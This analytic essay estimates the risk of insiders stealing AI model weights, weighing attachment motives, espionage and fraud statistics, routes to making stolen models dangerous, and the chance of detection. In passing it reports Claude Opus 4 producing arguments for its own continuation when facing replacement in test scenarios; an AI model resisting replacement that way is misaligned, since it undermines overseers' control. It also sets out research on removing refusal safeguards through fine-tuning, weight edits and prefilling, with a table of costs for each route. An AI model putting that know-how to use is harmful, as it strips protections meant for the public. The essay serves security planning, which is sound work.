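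*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, which would make the attachment itself a safety concern. The opposition Lai and Wu describe consisted of posts and petitions. It is weak evidence about insiders, because the users had no access to the weights.

Evidence about staff is thinner still. Wu quotes an OpenAI employee who called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. By contrast, Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes that model, released in 2024, as beloved by many users "both inside and outside Anthropic". Neither remark shows how many employees are attached to a model, or how strongly.

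### An employee who broke the rules for a model

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, broke his employer's rules on behalf of an AI system. He had been testing LaMDA, a conversational language model, for discriminatory or hateful speech, and his conversations with it convinced him that it was sentient. The Washington Post reported in June that he took his case to Google executives, who looked into it and rejected it. He then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of a congressional committee about what he considered Google's unethical conduct.

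Google put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality. Before he lost access to his account, he wrote to about 200 colleagues and asked them to take good care of LaMDA while he was away. He published a transcript of his conversations with it, and Google dismissed him in July.

Nothing in the public record suggests that Lemoine copied the model. He wanted others to recognise LaMDA as a person and wanted Google to seek its consent before experimenting on it, and stealing a copy would have achieved neither. His case shows that concern for a model can lead an employee to breach confidentiality, but not that it leads to theft. It is also a poor guide to how often either happens, because someone who breaks the rules to persuade the public becomes known, while someone who takes a copy home has reason to keep quiet.

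### Loyalty among spies

Espionage cases provide a longer record of what loyalty can lead people to do. Herbig's report, the source of the espionage counts, also classifies each spy's motives, including "divided loyalties", which means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States. Among the 67 Americans who began spying in 1990 or later, divided loyalties were the only or main motive for 35%, compared with 37% for money. They were at least one of the motives for 45%.

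Loyalty was the only or main motive for 22% of those who began before 1980 and 18% of those who began in the 1980s. Herbig attributes part of the increase to counting more types of offence, such as leaks and export violations. She also warns that judging motives from public sources is subjective, because spies who are caught tend to describe their intentions favourably.

Many of these people said they were helping someone. Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for three decades without pay, out of commitment to its revolution. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer who let an Israeli official photograph classified documents in his basement, told the judge, "I thought I was helping the state of Israel without harming the United States." An engineer who takes home a model their company is about to retire might give a similar explanation.

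Some spies have also acted out of attachment to a person. Herbig lists "ingratiation", the wish to win or keep someone's favour, as at least part of the motive for 22 of the 67 recent spies. Some were helping a husband or lover, and one was helping his imprisoned father. In an older count of 148 cases, Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* reports this motive in 60% of spies recruited by family or friends, but in only 17% of volunteers.

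These percentages show that loyalty is common among spies, but not that loyal people are more likely to spy. That depends on how common the same loyalty is among cleared people who never spy. The comparison between the two groups is called a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(loyalty | spies) ÷ P(loyalty | does not spy)

An overseer can update the odds that someone will spy by multiplying them by this ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and for a rare event they nearly equal its probability. The ratio's numerator is the 45%, and its denominator is the percentage of other cleared staff who feel a comparable loyalty. If that percentage were 10%, the ratio would be 4.5, and if it were 30%, the ratio would be 1.5. At 45%, the ratio would be 1, and knowing about the loyalty wouldn't change the odds. All three percentages for other staff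 are assumptions, because Herbig's database covers only offenders.

Fischer reports that 39% of Americans arrested for espionage had foreign relatives. He says this share is substantially higher than among cleared personnel in general, but gives no figure for them. He also says that in most cases the relative played no part in the recruitment. A tie that is more common among offenders can therefore help identify who is at higher risk without showing that the tie caused the crime.

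### Where the comparison with spies fails

A spy takes secrets for someone else, who has usually arranged to collect them, whereas an employee who steals a model to rescue it is loyal to the model itself. There may be no buyer, handler or foreign government involved, and the employee may not want to pass the file on.

The risk from attachment is likely to rise around retirements and major alterations, because an employee who fears losing a model knows when it will happen. A loyalty to Cuba or Israel can last for decades without such a deadline. An average yearly rate hides this rise in risk.

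A chatbot can also answer an employee directly, which a country or a cause cannot do. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* describes tests in fictional scenarios where Claude Opus 4, faced with replacement, produced arguments for its continued existence. Such arguments may move an employee who already cares about a model. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026), eight surveyed experts disagreed about how much bonding with an AI could sway staff.

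### Wanting to keep a system and wanting to do harm with it

An employee who wants to keep a model because they would miss talking to it gains nothing by making it dangerous, for example by training it to help with biological weapons. Attachment may even make it less likely that someone secretly builds a dangerous AI from a safe one. An employee who cares about a model may turn down a bribe from someone who would misuse it, report a colleague who plans to remove its refusals, or press for tighter security. Lemoine's request to his colleagues was similarly protective.

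Strong attachment to an AI may make someone more likely to try to steal it, but make the stolen copy less likely to be dangerous. Some risk remains even if the thief means well and doesn't alter the copy, because it runs without the developer's filters and monitoring.

A rescued model is also likely to be an old one. Older models are usually less capable than the newest, but the gap can be small. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 dated 29 September 2025 is due for retirement 14 months later, on 30 November 2026. If a model could help cause serious harm when it was new, it could still do so after 14 months.

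Attachment can also lead someone to alter a model in a way they regard as kind. Many of the GPT-4o protesters objected to changes OpenAI made while the model was still in service. Wu counts 5,746 posts opposing interventions in its behaviour, including safety mechanisms and the automatic switching of sensitive conversations to other models. An employee who shared this view might remove safeguards to restore the model's "real" character.

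### Updating the estimate

Suppose that 20 of the 200 people at the illustrative laboratory are attached to the model, and that each of them is ten times as likely to attempt theft as an unattached colleague. Both numbers are assumptions, as is the rate of 1 in 10,000 a year for everyone else. An attached person's yearly risk is then 1 in 1,000. The expected number of attempts for the whole group rises from 0.02 a year to

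180 × 0.0001 + 20 × 0.001 = 0.038

The group's risk less than doubles, because nothing has changed for the other 180 people.

Attached people would make 0.020 of the 0.038 expected attempts, or 53%, although they are only 10% of the staff. Attachment is thus about 5.3 times as common among those who attempt theft as among those who don't, and this is the likelihood ratio. If the overseer knows nothing about a particular employee, that person's estimated yearly risk is the group average of 1.9 in 10,000. Learning that the employee is attached multiplies this by 5.3, which gives 1 in 1,000 again. The ratio is 5.3 instead of ten because it compares the attached person with the average for all employees, including attached ones.

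The same distinction determines whether the total should rise. If 1 in 10,000 is the rate for people without attachment, the total becomes 0.038. If it is an average over a workforce that already includes attached people, the total stays at 0.02, with a yearly risk of about 5 in 10,000 for an attached person and about 0.5 in 10,000 for an unattached one. An overseer who takes an average from past records and then adds an allowance for attachment may count the same risk twice.

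No study has measured how much more likely attached employees are to attempt theft. The table shows how much the estimated probability depends on this figure, assuming 20 attached employees and a rate of 1 in 10,000 among unattached ones.

| Risk of an attached person, relative to an unattached one | Expected attempts a year | Chance of at least one attempt in five years | Share of attempts by attached people |
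|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.019 | 9.1% | 5% |
| Equal | 0.020 | 9.5% | 10% |
| Twice | 0.022 | 10.4% | 18% |
| Ten times | 0.038 | 17.3% | 53% |
| A hundred times | 0.218 | 67% | 92% |

If attachment doubles a person's chance of stealing the AI, it hardly changes the total risk, but if it multiplies that chance by a hundred, it accounts for most of the total. The evidence from users, spies and Lemoine cannot show which figure is closer to the truth. The table also assumes that each person acts alone, though attached colleagues might act together.

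These figures count attempts, some of which would aim only to rescue the AI. If attached people are ten times as likely to attempt theft and the laboratory's other assumed factors stay the same, the five-year probability of the whole event rises from 1.2% to about 2.3%. If their good intentions lowered the chance of a dangerous result from 0.8 to 0.2, that probability would be about 1.4%. The chance of a dangerous result would have to fall to 0.08 for attached people to cancel the tenfold rise completely.

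Even in the tenfold case, about 199 of every 200 attached people would not attempt a theft within five years. If attachment were grounds for dismissal, almost everyone dismissed would be someone who wasn't going to steal, and other attached people would learn to hide how they feel.

### Weakening the motive

An overseer can instead give attached people less reason to act. At the illustrative laboratory, removing the whole tenfold effect of attachment would lower expected attempts from 0.038 to 0.02 a year. They would fall further only if the overseer also reduced the other motives for theft.

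In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. This addresses the fear that a retired model will be lost for good. Anthropic also promised to interview models before retirement and record their preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

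An employee who believes Anthropic's promise to preserve its models has no need to steal one to save it from deletion. But an archived model does little for someone who misses talking to it, and the promise does not rule out altering it. Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying subscribers and, on request, to developers. It did not promise to keep later models available, because the cost of serving old models grows roughly in line with their number.

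Keeping some models available has not satisfied everyone. In November 2026, Fiora Starlight wrote in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, on behalf of a group called Anima Labs, that retiring models against their apparent wishes is disrespectful to them. This is open advocacy and no sign of an intention to steal, but it shows that people can object to retirement even when the weights survive.

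Preserving a model's weights also creates a security risk. In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström imagines a company discovering after release that a model has extremely dangerous abilities. He argues that keeping the weights could then be reckless, because an outsider might steal them or an AI might copy them out, so a company should not promise in advance to keep everything. The objection is strong for such a model, but for ordinary retired models the risk depends on who can still read the file. If a laboratory cuts the number of readers from 200 to 5 when it archives a model, expected attempts on that model fall from 0.02 to 0.0005 a year at the assumed rate. If all 200 keep access, the laboratory has another file to guard. When it must delete a dangerous model, it can remove access before announcing the decision, so that nobody learns of the deadline while they can still copy the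 weights.

The case for giving notice before retirement rests partly on Lai's finding about posts that described GPT-4o's removal as forced on users. About 52% of these posts also made claims about rights or consent, compared with about 15% of posts that used little or no language about force. However, only 31 posts described the removal as forced, and the study shows only an association. OpenAI gave notice the second time, but Wu's daily counts still peaked around the retirement itself.

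Advance notice of a model's retirement may help stop rumours. IBTimes UK's *Redditors Who Believe They Are in Relationships With AI Launch Petition* reports that people who describe Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a companion petitioned to keep it, although nobody in their discussion had confirmed a shutdown date. Anthropic later gave developers two months' notice of its retirement. But notice also gives employees time to prepare a theft, and they may know the plans long before customers do. A laboratory can reduce this risk by restricting access to the weights before announcing the retirement.

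An authorised way to object would give employees an alternative to breaking the rules. Lemoine's case suggests that being heard is not enough, since he went outside Google after executives had considered and rejected his claim. A more useful process would let reviewers grant part of what the employee wants, such as supervised conversations with the archived model on the company's own machines. Anthropic's commitments include interviews for models and guidance for users, but no such process for staff.

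Some of these measures might strengthen the attachment they are meant to make harmless. After Opus 3's retirement interview, Anthropic gave the model a place to publish essays, which The Decoder listed among steps that blur the line between philosophical caution and marketing. The correlation of 0.43 may indicate that seeing an AI as more human-like makes people more attached to it. If so, treating a retired model as a correspondent could increase the number of employees attached to it, even as it gives each of them less reason to steal it. Supervised access to an archived model carries less of this risk if the company presents the model as a piece of software.

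## What could one person build from what they took?

The third factor in the chain, P(dangerous | obtains), is the chance that a thief turns what they took into a working system that can do serious harm. The assumed value for the illustrative laboratory was 0.8, which is plausible for someone who holds the weights of a very capable model but far too high for someone who has only the source code or only a collection of the model's answers.

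For the weights, the factor is itself a product of three chances, each given the ones before it:

P(dangerous | has the weights) = P(model is capable enough) × P(thief can run it) × P(thief can make it comply)

The overseer should know most about the first, because developers test their models for dangerous abilities. The other two depend on the thief's equipment, money and skill.

### Running the copy

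A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the processors' memory. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Eight of them hold a one-terabyte model with little room to spare, and sixteen run it comfortably. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, which the later estimates also use, sixteen chips cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month.

Compressing the weights lowers the bill. If a one-terabyte file stores each weight as a 16-bit number, rounding to 4 bits shrinks it to 250 gigabytes but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Two chips are then enough, for $6 an hour.

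Software for running large models is freely available, and engineers at AI companies routinely use such tools. Anyone who can get the file out can therefore probably run it, unless the company renting them the chips becomes suspicious.

### Why training can undo training

A language model acquires its knowledge during pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. A much shorter second stage teaches it which requests to refuse. This stage mostly changes whether the model answers and leaves its knowledge in place. Further training that rewards compliance reverses the change. This works quickly because a model that learns to comply with some harmful requests also begins to comply with others that were not in its training.

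Developers have had little success building refusals that survive further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier work and found that attackers could consistently undo such safeguards within several hundred training steps, each a small update to the model's weights.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It subjected 21 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, a program tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging. An automated judge scored the replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they were compliant, specific and convincing. The researchers excluded any setting that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth, since a ruined model is little use to an attacker. Without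 that limit, one model's knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%.

At least one attack raised each of the 21 models' harm scores above 0.74. Ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (individual weights) reached 0.86 to 0.90. Five of the 21 had extra defences. The most effective defence, TAR, lowered the worst harm score by 0.12, but even before any tampering, the defended model scored about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended version.

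Some of the attacks used only harmless training data, and these also weakened refusals, though less. So an engineer who takes a model home out of attachment and only adjusts its personality may weaken its safeguards without meaning to.

These models were small, whereas a terabyte file holds about 500 billion parameters at 16 bits each. But the few larger models that Hossain and colleagues tried were no more resistant to attack. One with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93 after an attack that used 64 examples, while its 8-billion-parameter relative reached 0.83.

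A defence's performance also depends on how hard the tester tries to break it. When the researchers limited the attacker to 64 steps and mostly harmless data, a carefully tuned defence cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, scores were 0.82 or higher even with the tuned defences. Inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps, but independent testers have found that the best last several hundred. An overseer should therefore discount a developer's claim that its refusals are hard to remove.

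Training may not be necessary. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (May 2026) tested two simple techniques that involve no training. One edits the weights to cancel a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal. The other writes the start of the model's reply, so that the model continues it instead of declining. They tried both techniques on TAR and on SEAM, a defence designed to make harmful training wreck the model.

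The weight edit alone raised the share of harmful requests answered by an 8-billion-parameter model with SEAM from 0–2% to 73–96%, depending on the set of requests. TAR did better on one set, where the share was 26%. On another, the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what it calls the same search, so TAR's real resistance is uncertain. The counting favoured the attacker, because a request counted as answered if any of 96 variants of the edit worked. But ten variants chosen in advance achieved 85% of the full effect on average.

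The cost is small in any case. O'Brien and colleagues ran a 10,000-step attack on a 6.9-billion-parameter model in about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at the assumed price. If cost grows in proportion to model size, the same attack on a 500-billion-parameter model would take about 2,500 chip-hours and cost $7,400. Removing refusals in 500 steps would cost a twentieth of that, about $370, and would take the thief a working day on sixteen chips.

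Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the work laborious, which it currently is not. A thief who wants to make a stolen model comply probably has a better than 90% chance of success.

But none of these scores shows that the answers were correct. A model can describe a weapon fluently and get it wrong, so its underlying ability matters more than whether it refuses.

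### Knowledge that the model never had

O'Brien and colleagues tried keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Some were trained on unfiltered text. For others, a filter first removed documents that used vocabulary associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Filtering led to much lower scores on these questions but did not lower scores on unrelated subjects.

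The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, over ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

Restoring a model's missing knowledge is harder than removing its refusals. Removing a refusal means changing a single tendency, and a few dozen examples can be enough. But an attacker has to supply missing knowledge, because no reward can draw out a fact that the model never encountered, and learning one fact about a virus does not teach it the next. The attacker therefore needs many of the right documents and enough expertise to recognise them.

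O'Brien and colleagues consider the documents a bigger obstacle than the computing, since anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more for little extra money. For their tests, they borrowed datasets and questions that had cost over $200,000 to make, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help.

An insider may be able to avoid that expense. If a laboratory filters dangerous documents out of its training data and keeps them, it has compiled the dataset that the attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish theirs. A laboratory that relies on filtering should delete the removed text or guard it as closely as the weights.

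Filtering also fails if the user supplies the information. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer before each question, the filtered models answered well. An additional defence, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented this. But no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. They point out that someone who can find the passage can also read it, so the model's help is worth less in that case.

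Researchers disagree about how durable the effect is. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much text to restore it as after filtering alone, though the model had only a billion parameters. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) attacked the *Deep Ignorance* models and report that a preparatory step requiring few resources nearly erased the filtered model's advantage on the attack's own training questions. Their attacks lasted only 293 steps, and the filtered model still scored slightly lower on questions held back from training, so their results weaken the case for filtering without refuting it.

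The method works best where the danger lies in specialised facts. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving viral proteins out of the training data made biological models worse at viral proteins but no worse at others. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit dangerous abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attack and defence are in computer security. Filtering for attitudes, such as toxicity, has not produced effects that last as well.

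Against insiders, filtering training data has an advantage over request filters and account monitoring because its effect remains in a stolen copy of the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. A thief who wanted that knowledge would then have to steal the database as well.

### Making a weaker model dangerous

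A thief could try to make a stolen model more dangerous. OpenAI tested this on its own model, gpt-oss, before publishing the weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

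First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its other abilities. Then they trained it to use a web browser on biology problems and, separately, to solve 264 competition-style hacking challenges. The biology training helped considerably, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The altered model beat o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

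The hacking training achieved little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and neither the altered model nor o3 could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. Repeated attempts might make up for some of this. The researchers estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it could try each one 367 times. An attacker can make that many attempts on a private machine, but is unlikely to do so unnoticed on a live target.

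OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might have got further.

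The experiment is reassuring about weak models, because a well-funded specialist team using OpenAI's own training software did not raise gpt-oss to OpenAI's High threshold. But someone who steals a model from a leading laboratory may get one that has already reached it. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, it was already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing such weapons. Those safeguards would do little to prevent misuse of a stolen copy.

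The chance of a dangerous result therefore depends mostly on which model the thief took. Suppose that a thief who means to misuse the model has a 95% chance of running it and a 95% chance of making it comply. If the overseer is 90% sure that the model is capable of serious harm, the chance of a dangerous result is 0.81, close to the illustrative laboratory's 0.8. For a model with only a 5% chance of being that capable, it is 0.045. These inputs are all assumptions. A laboratory that guards several models should calculate this factor separately for each, because an average would overstate the danger from the old models and understate the danger from the newest.

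### With the code and methods

An insider who takes only source code and what they remember has to train a new model, which requires computing power that few individuals can pay for. RAND estimated that training GPT-4 took thousands of processor-years. At $3 an hour, a processor-year costs about $26,000, so a thousand cost $26 million. The insider would also need somewhere to run thousands of processors at once, and people to keep them working.

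Data is the other limit. If a leading model is trained on 10 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), the text takes up about 40 terabytes, forty times the size of the illustrative weights file. Much of it is public, but someone has to collect and clean it. The expert-written examples and practice tasks used in the later stages of training are mostly private.

The *Deep Ignorance* models indicate what a small budget buys. A common rule puts the number of arithmetic operations in training at six times the parameters times the tokens, which gives

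6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10^22

A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 16,000 hours, which would cost $48,000 at the assumed price. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model could correctly answer half of a set of four-option questions on biology relevant to weapons, but always choosing the longest option scores 46%. They were not trying to build a competitive model, and a lone builder with $48,000 could not build one either.

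The cost of training a model to a given level of performance is falling. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods halve the computing needed about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 at a reported training cost of $78 million. If that cost halved every eight months, training an equally good model would cost about $1.7 million by November 2026, 44 months later. Halving times of five and 14 months would give $0.2 million and $9 million.

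The concern is a model capable of serious harm, not GPT-4. Suppose such a model costs $500 million to train today. At the same rate of decline, the cost would fall to about $2.8 million in five years and $1 million in six. If the cost instead halved every 14 months, it would take more than ten years to reach $1 million. An overseer planning five years ahead should therefore treat this route as nearly closed to a lone individual now, and possibly open to a small, well-funded group by the end of that period.

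The same estimate helps to value the stolen methods. If a laboratory's private techniques are a year ahead of published ones (again an assumption), they cut the computing bill by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. That is a large saving for a rival company with a data centre, but it makes no practical difference to someone with $50,000, because the bill is still thousands of times too large.

A builder can also save money by starting from an open-weight model and applying the stolen methods to it. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, so these methods are worth stealing. The gpt-oss experiment resembles this case, because OpenAI's staff applied the company's private training software to a model that anyone could soon download. The result stayed below the High threshold, but OpenAI had already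 used that software to train gpt-oss, which left less to gain. A stolen method might improve another company's model more.

### With the model's answers

Someone who can't take the weights or the code may still be able to ask the model questions and keep its replies. In distillation, the builder trains a second model, the student, on these replies. The builder normally starts from an open-weight model that can already write and reason, so the student only has to learn what the original does better.

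In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to its model Claude. It counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Assuming each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, the total is 16 billion tokens, or about 64 gigabytes of text. At RAND's 2024 figure of under half a cent per thousand tokens, generating that text would cost less than $80,000. Training a student model of 100 billion parameters on it would add about $20,000, by the same rule as before.

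An employee with internal access might not need fake accounts. One person's script, running at ten exchanges a second, would collect 16 million exchanges in under three weeks, and the employer would pay for them.

Distillation transfers what the replies contain, such as a way of setting out an argument or skill at the kinds of task the builder asked about, but not what the questions never covered. O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment in which distillation on filtered data produced small student models that durably lacked an unwanted ability. A student can also learn what a good answer looks like without learning how to produce one. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on a stronger internal model's successful solutions to hacking challenges, and its scores did not improve.

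Dangerous knowledge is particularly hard to extract this way from a public service, because the model refuses the relevant questions and the student model learns nothing useful from refusals. An insider who can query a "helpful-only" variant does not face this obstacle. A laboratory therefore leaves this route open if it limits who can copy the weights but lets hundreds of staff query such a variant without restriction.

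### Comparing the routes

The table lists what each route would need for the illustrative one-terabyte model. The money and time are rough estimates based on the figures above, assuming $3 per chip-hour.

| Route | Skill | Hardware | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the weights unchanged | Experience of running large models | 16 chips, or 2 with compression | $6 to $48 an hour | Days |
| Remove refusals | Experience of fine-tuning | 16 chips | $400 to $7,000 | Hours to a week |
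| Add dangerous skills | Experts in training and in the subject | About 250 chips | $1 million or more | Two months or more |
| Rebuild from code and methods | A research team | Thousands of chips | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars | Many months |
| Distil from answers | Experience of fine-tuning | About 60 chips | About $100,000 | About a month |

Only the first two rows are clearly within reach of one employee acting alone. A well-paid engineer could afford distillation, but the student model might be no more dangerous than the open model it started from.

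A reasonable working estimate of the chance of a dangerous result might be 0.8 if the person took the weights of a highly capable model, 0.1 if they took its answers and 0.02 if they took only the code. These values are judgements, because no experiment has measured the chances. The last two are for a lone builder and could be several times higher for someone backed by a company or government.

An overseer who combines the routes has to weight them by successful thefts rather than attempts. Suppose that half of all attempts target the weights and succeed 30% of the time, while the other half target code and succeed 90% of the time. Three quarters of successful thieves then hold only code. If a thief builds a dangerous system with probability 0.8 from the weights and 0.02 from code, the average across successful thefts is about 0.22. Yet the weights account for 93% of the danger, because 0.5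 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.12 of all attempts lead to a dangerous system through the weights, and only 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.009 through code. A laboratory in this position would see mostly code thefts and could easily conclude that it should spend its security budget on preventing them.

### How much the theft adds

A person who wants a dangerous AI system need not steal one if a comparable model is available to download. The risk that a theft adds is the difference between two cases:

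added risk = P(serious harm | theft) − P(serious harm | no theft)

If no comparable model is available, the second term is close to zero and the theft accounts for nearly all of the risk. If an equally capable open model exists, the two terms are nearly equal.

Open models are only months behind closed ones. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models lagged by six to 12 months, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at several months. In a May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimated four months.

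Suppose someone who steals a newly released model has a 10% chance of causing serious harm with it over a year, and would have a 2% chance with the best open model available at the time. Open models catch up after four months, so if the risk accumulates evenly, the theft adds 8 percentage points × 4/12, or about 2.7 points. If the thief takes the model three months before its release, the lead lasts seven months and the theft adds about 4.7 points. The 10%, the 2% and the three months are all assumptions.

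For the same reason, taking a retired model is less dangerous. Anthropic is withdrawing a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months. If open models lag by four months, they would have matched it for ten of those months. An employee who takes such a model out of attachment may still break the law and betray the company's trust, but adds little to what anyone can already download.

The lag could be longer than four months in some cases. The four-month figure describes general ability, and open models may trail by more in a particular dangerous field, especially if their developers filter the training data. Developers might also stop publishing weights once their models become dangerous enough, which would make the lead last much longer. A helpful-only variant or an unreleased model may have no open equivalent.

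Comparisons with open models also need care. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open models and found that on most biology tests, at least one already scored at or near its level. They judged that releasing gpt-oss added little risk. The true difference between the models was probably even smaller than they measured, because they gave the worst-case training only to their own model.

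Even so, Bengio and colleagues warn that successive open releases can raise the total risk substantially, even if each looks acceptable compared with earlier ones. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own method. If five releases each add one percentage point, the 2% in the example becomes 7%. A theft that would have added 8 points a year at the start would then add only 3, although the person holding the stolen model would be just as dangerous as before. The laboratory could fairly report that its security matters less than it did, but that should not much reassure a regulator responsible for the total risk.

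## Would anyone notice in time?

Someone may notice a theft while the insider is preparing it, while the data is being copied out, or only later, when the insider is altering or running the stolen system. Noticing it before or during the copying lowers the chance that an attempt obtains the weights, assumed to be 0.3 at the illustrative laboratory. Noticing it afterwards lowers the chance that nobody stops the result in time, assumed to be 0.5.

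| Stage | Traces | Who could see them |
|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | Remarks, changes of mood, logins at odd hours, reading files outside one's job | Colleagues, managers, monitoring software |
| During the theft | Bulk copying, compression, a large transfer to a cloud folder or a removable drive | Security staff who read the logs |
| Afterwards | Rented or purchased chips, bills, electricity use, whatever the model produces | Cloud companies, hardware sellers, friends, police |

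The laboratory can collect most of the evidence from the first two stages, but outsiders hold most of it from the last stage. They have no reason to connect that evidence with a theft unless the laboratory has already noticed that something is missing.

### How long spies and fraudsters last

Fischer tabulates how long 148 Americans convicted of espionage between 1945 and 1998 had been spying when the authorities caught them.

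| Length of espionage | Military (73 people) | Civilian (75 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the first attempt | 37% | 17% |
| Less than a year | 19% | 21% |
| One to five years | 25% | 37% |
| Five years or more | 19% | 25% |

(The 17% is the printed figure, rounded. The table's own count of 12 people out of 75 gives 16%.)

The first row matters most for model weights, because someone who copies a weights file has everything after one successful transfer. By contrast, a spy who passes documents for years does more damage each year, so an arrest after eleven months still prevents much of it.

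The chance of catching an employee who takes a model home may be even lower than 17%. Almost 40% of the spies who volunteered failed at the first attempt, compared with 7% of those who were recruited. Volunteers usually began by contacting foreign officials, which probably exposed many of them, but an employee who wants the model for themselves doesn't have to contact anyone.

These figures leave out uncaught spies. Taylor and Snow (2010), who compiled a similar set of American cases from public sources, acknowledge that their data has the same gap. Leaving out these spies makes early detection look more common than it is. If one spy went undetected for each spy in Fischer's table, the share stopped at the first attempt, military and civilian together, would fall from 26% to 13%. Long careers are also undercounted, because some spies were probably still active when the count ended. According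 to Herbig, John Walker, a US Navy radioman, had been spying for 20 years when the authorities caught him in 1985, so a count that ended in 1984 would not have included him.

Workplace fraud is a civilian comparison with many more cases. Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026) describes a study of 2,402 frauds in 143 countries by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). Accounting Today reports that the typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third lasted less than six months and 5% lasted more than five years, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. These figures also omit anyone who was never caught.

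Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, almost three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. Employees provided 55% of the tips, according to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*. Employees also found the recorder in OpenAI's conference room.

The 84% in the Folsom headline is less useful than it looks because it has no matching figure for honest staff. If we assume that half of honest employees also show a red flag, seeing one multiplies the odds of fraud by only 1.7. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the red flag associated with the largest losses is excessive pressure from within the organisation. Most staff at an AI company might be under such pressure before a major release.

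### Why nearly every alarm would be false

Software can watch everyone at once, but it also flags innocent people. Suppose the laboratory screens all 200 people once a year. The screening flags 90% of those who attempt theft (its sensitivity) and 2.1% of those who don't (its false-positive rate). At the assumed attempt rate of 1 in 10,000, a year of screening produces

true alarms: 200 × 0.0001 × 0.90 = 0.018

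false alarms: 200 × 0.9999 × 0.021 = 4.2

About one alarm in 235 is real. The laboratory would investigate four innocent people a year and identify a genuine thief about once every 56 years.

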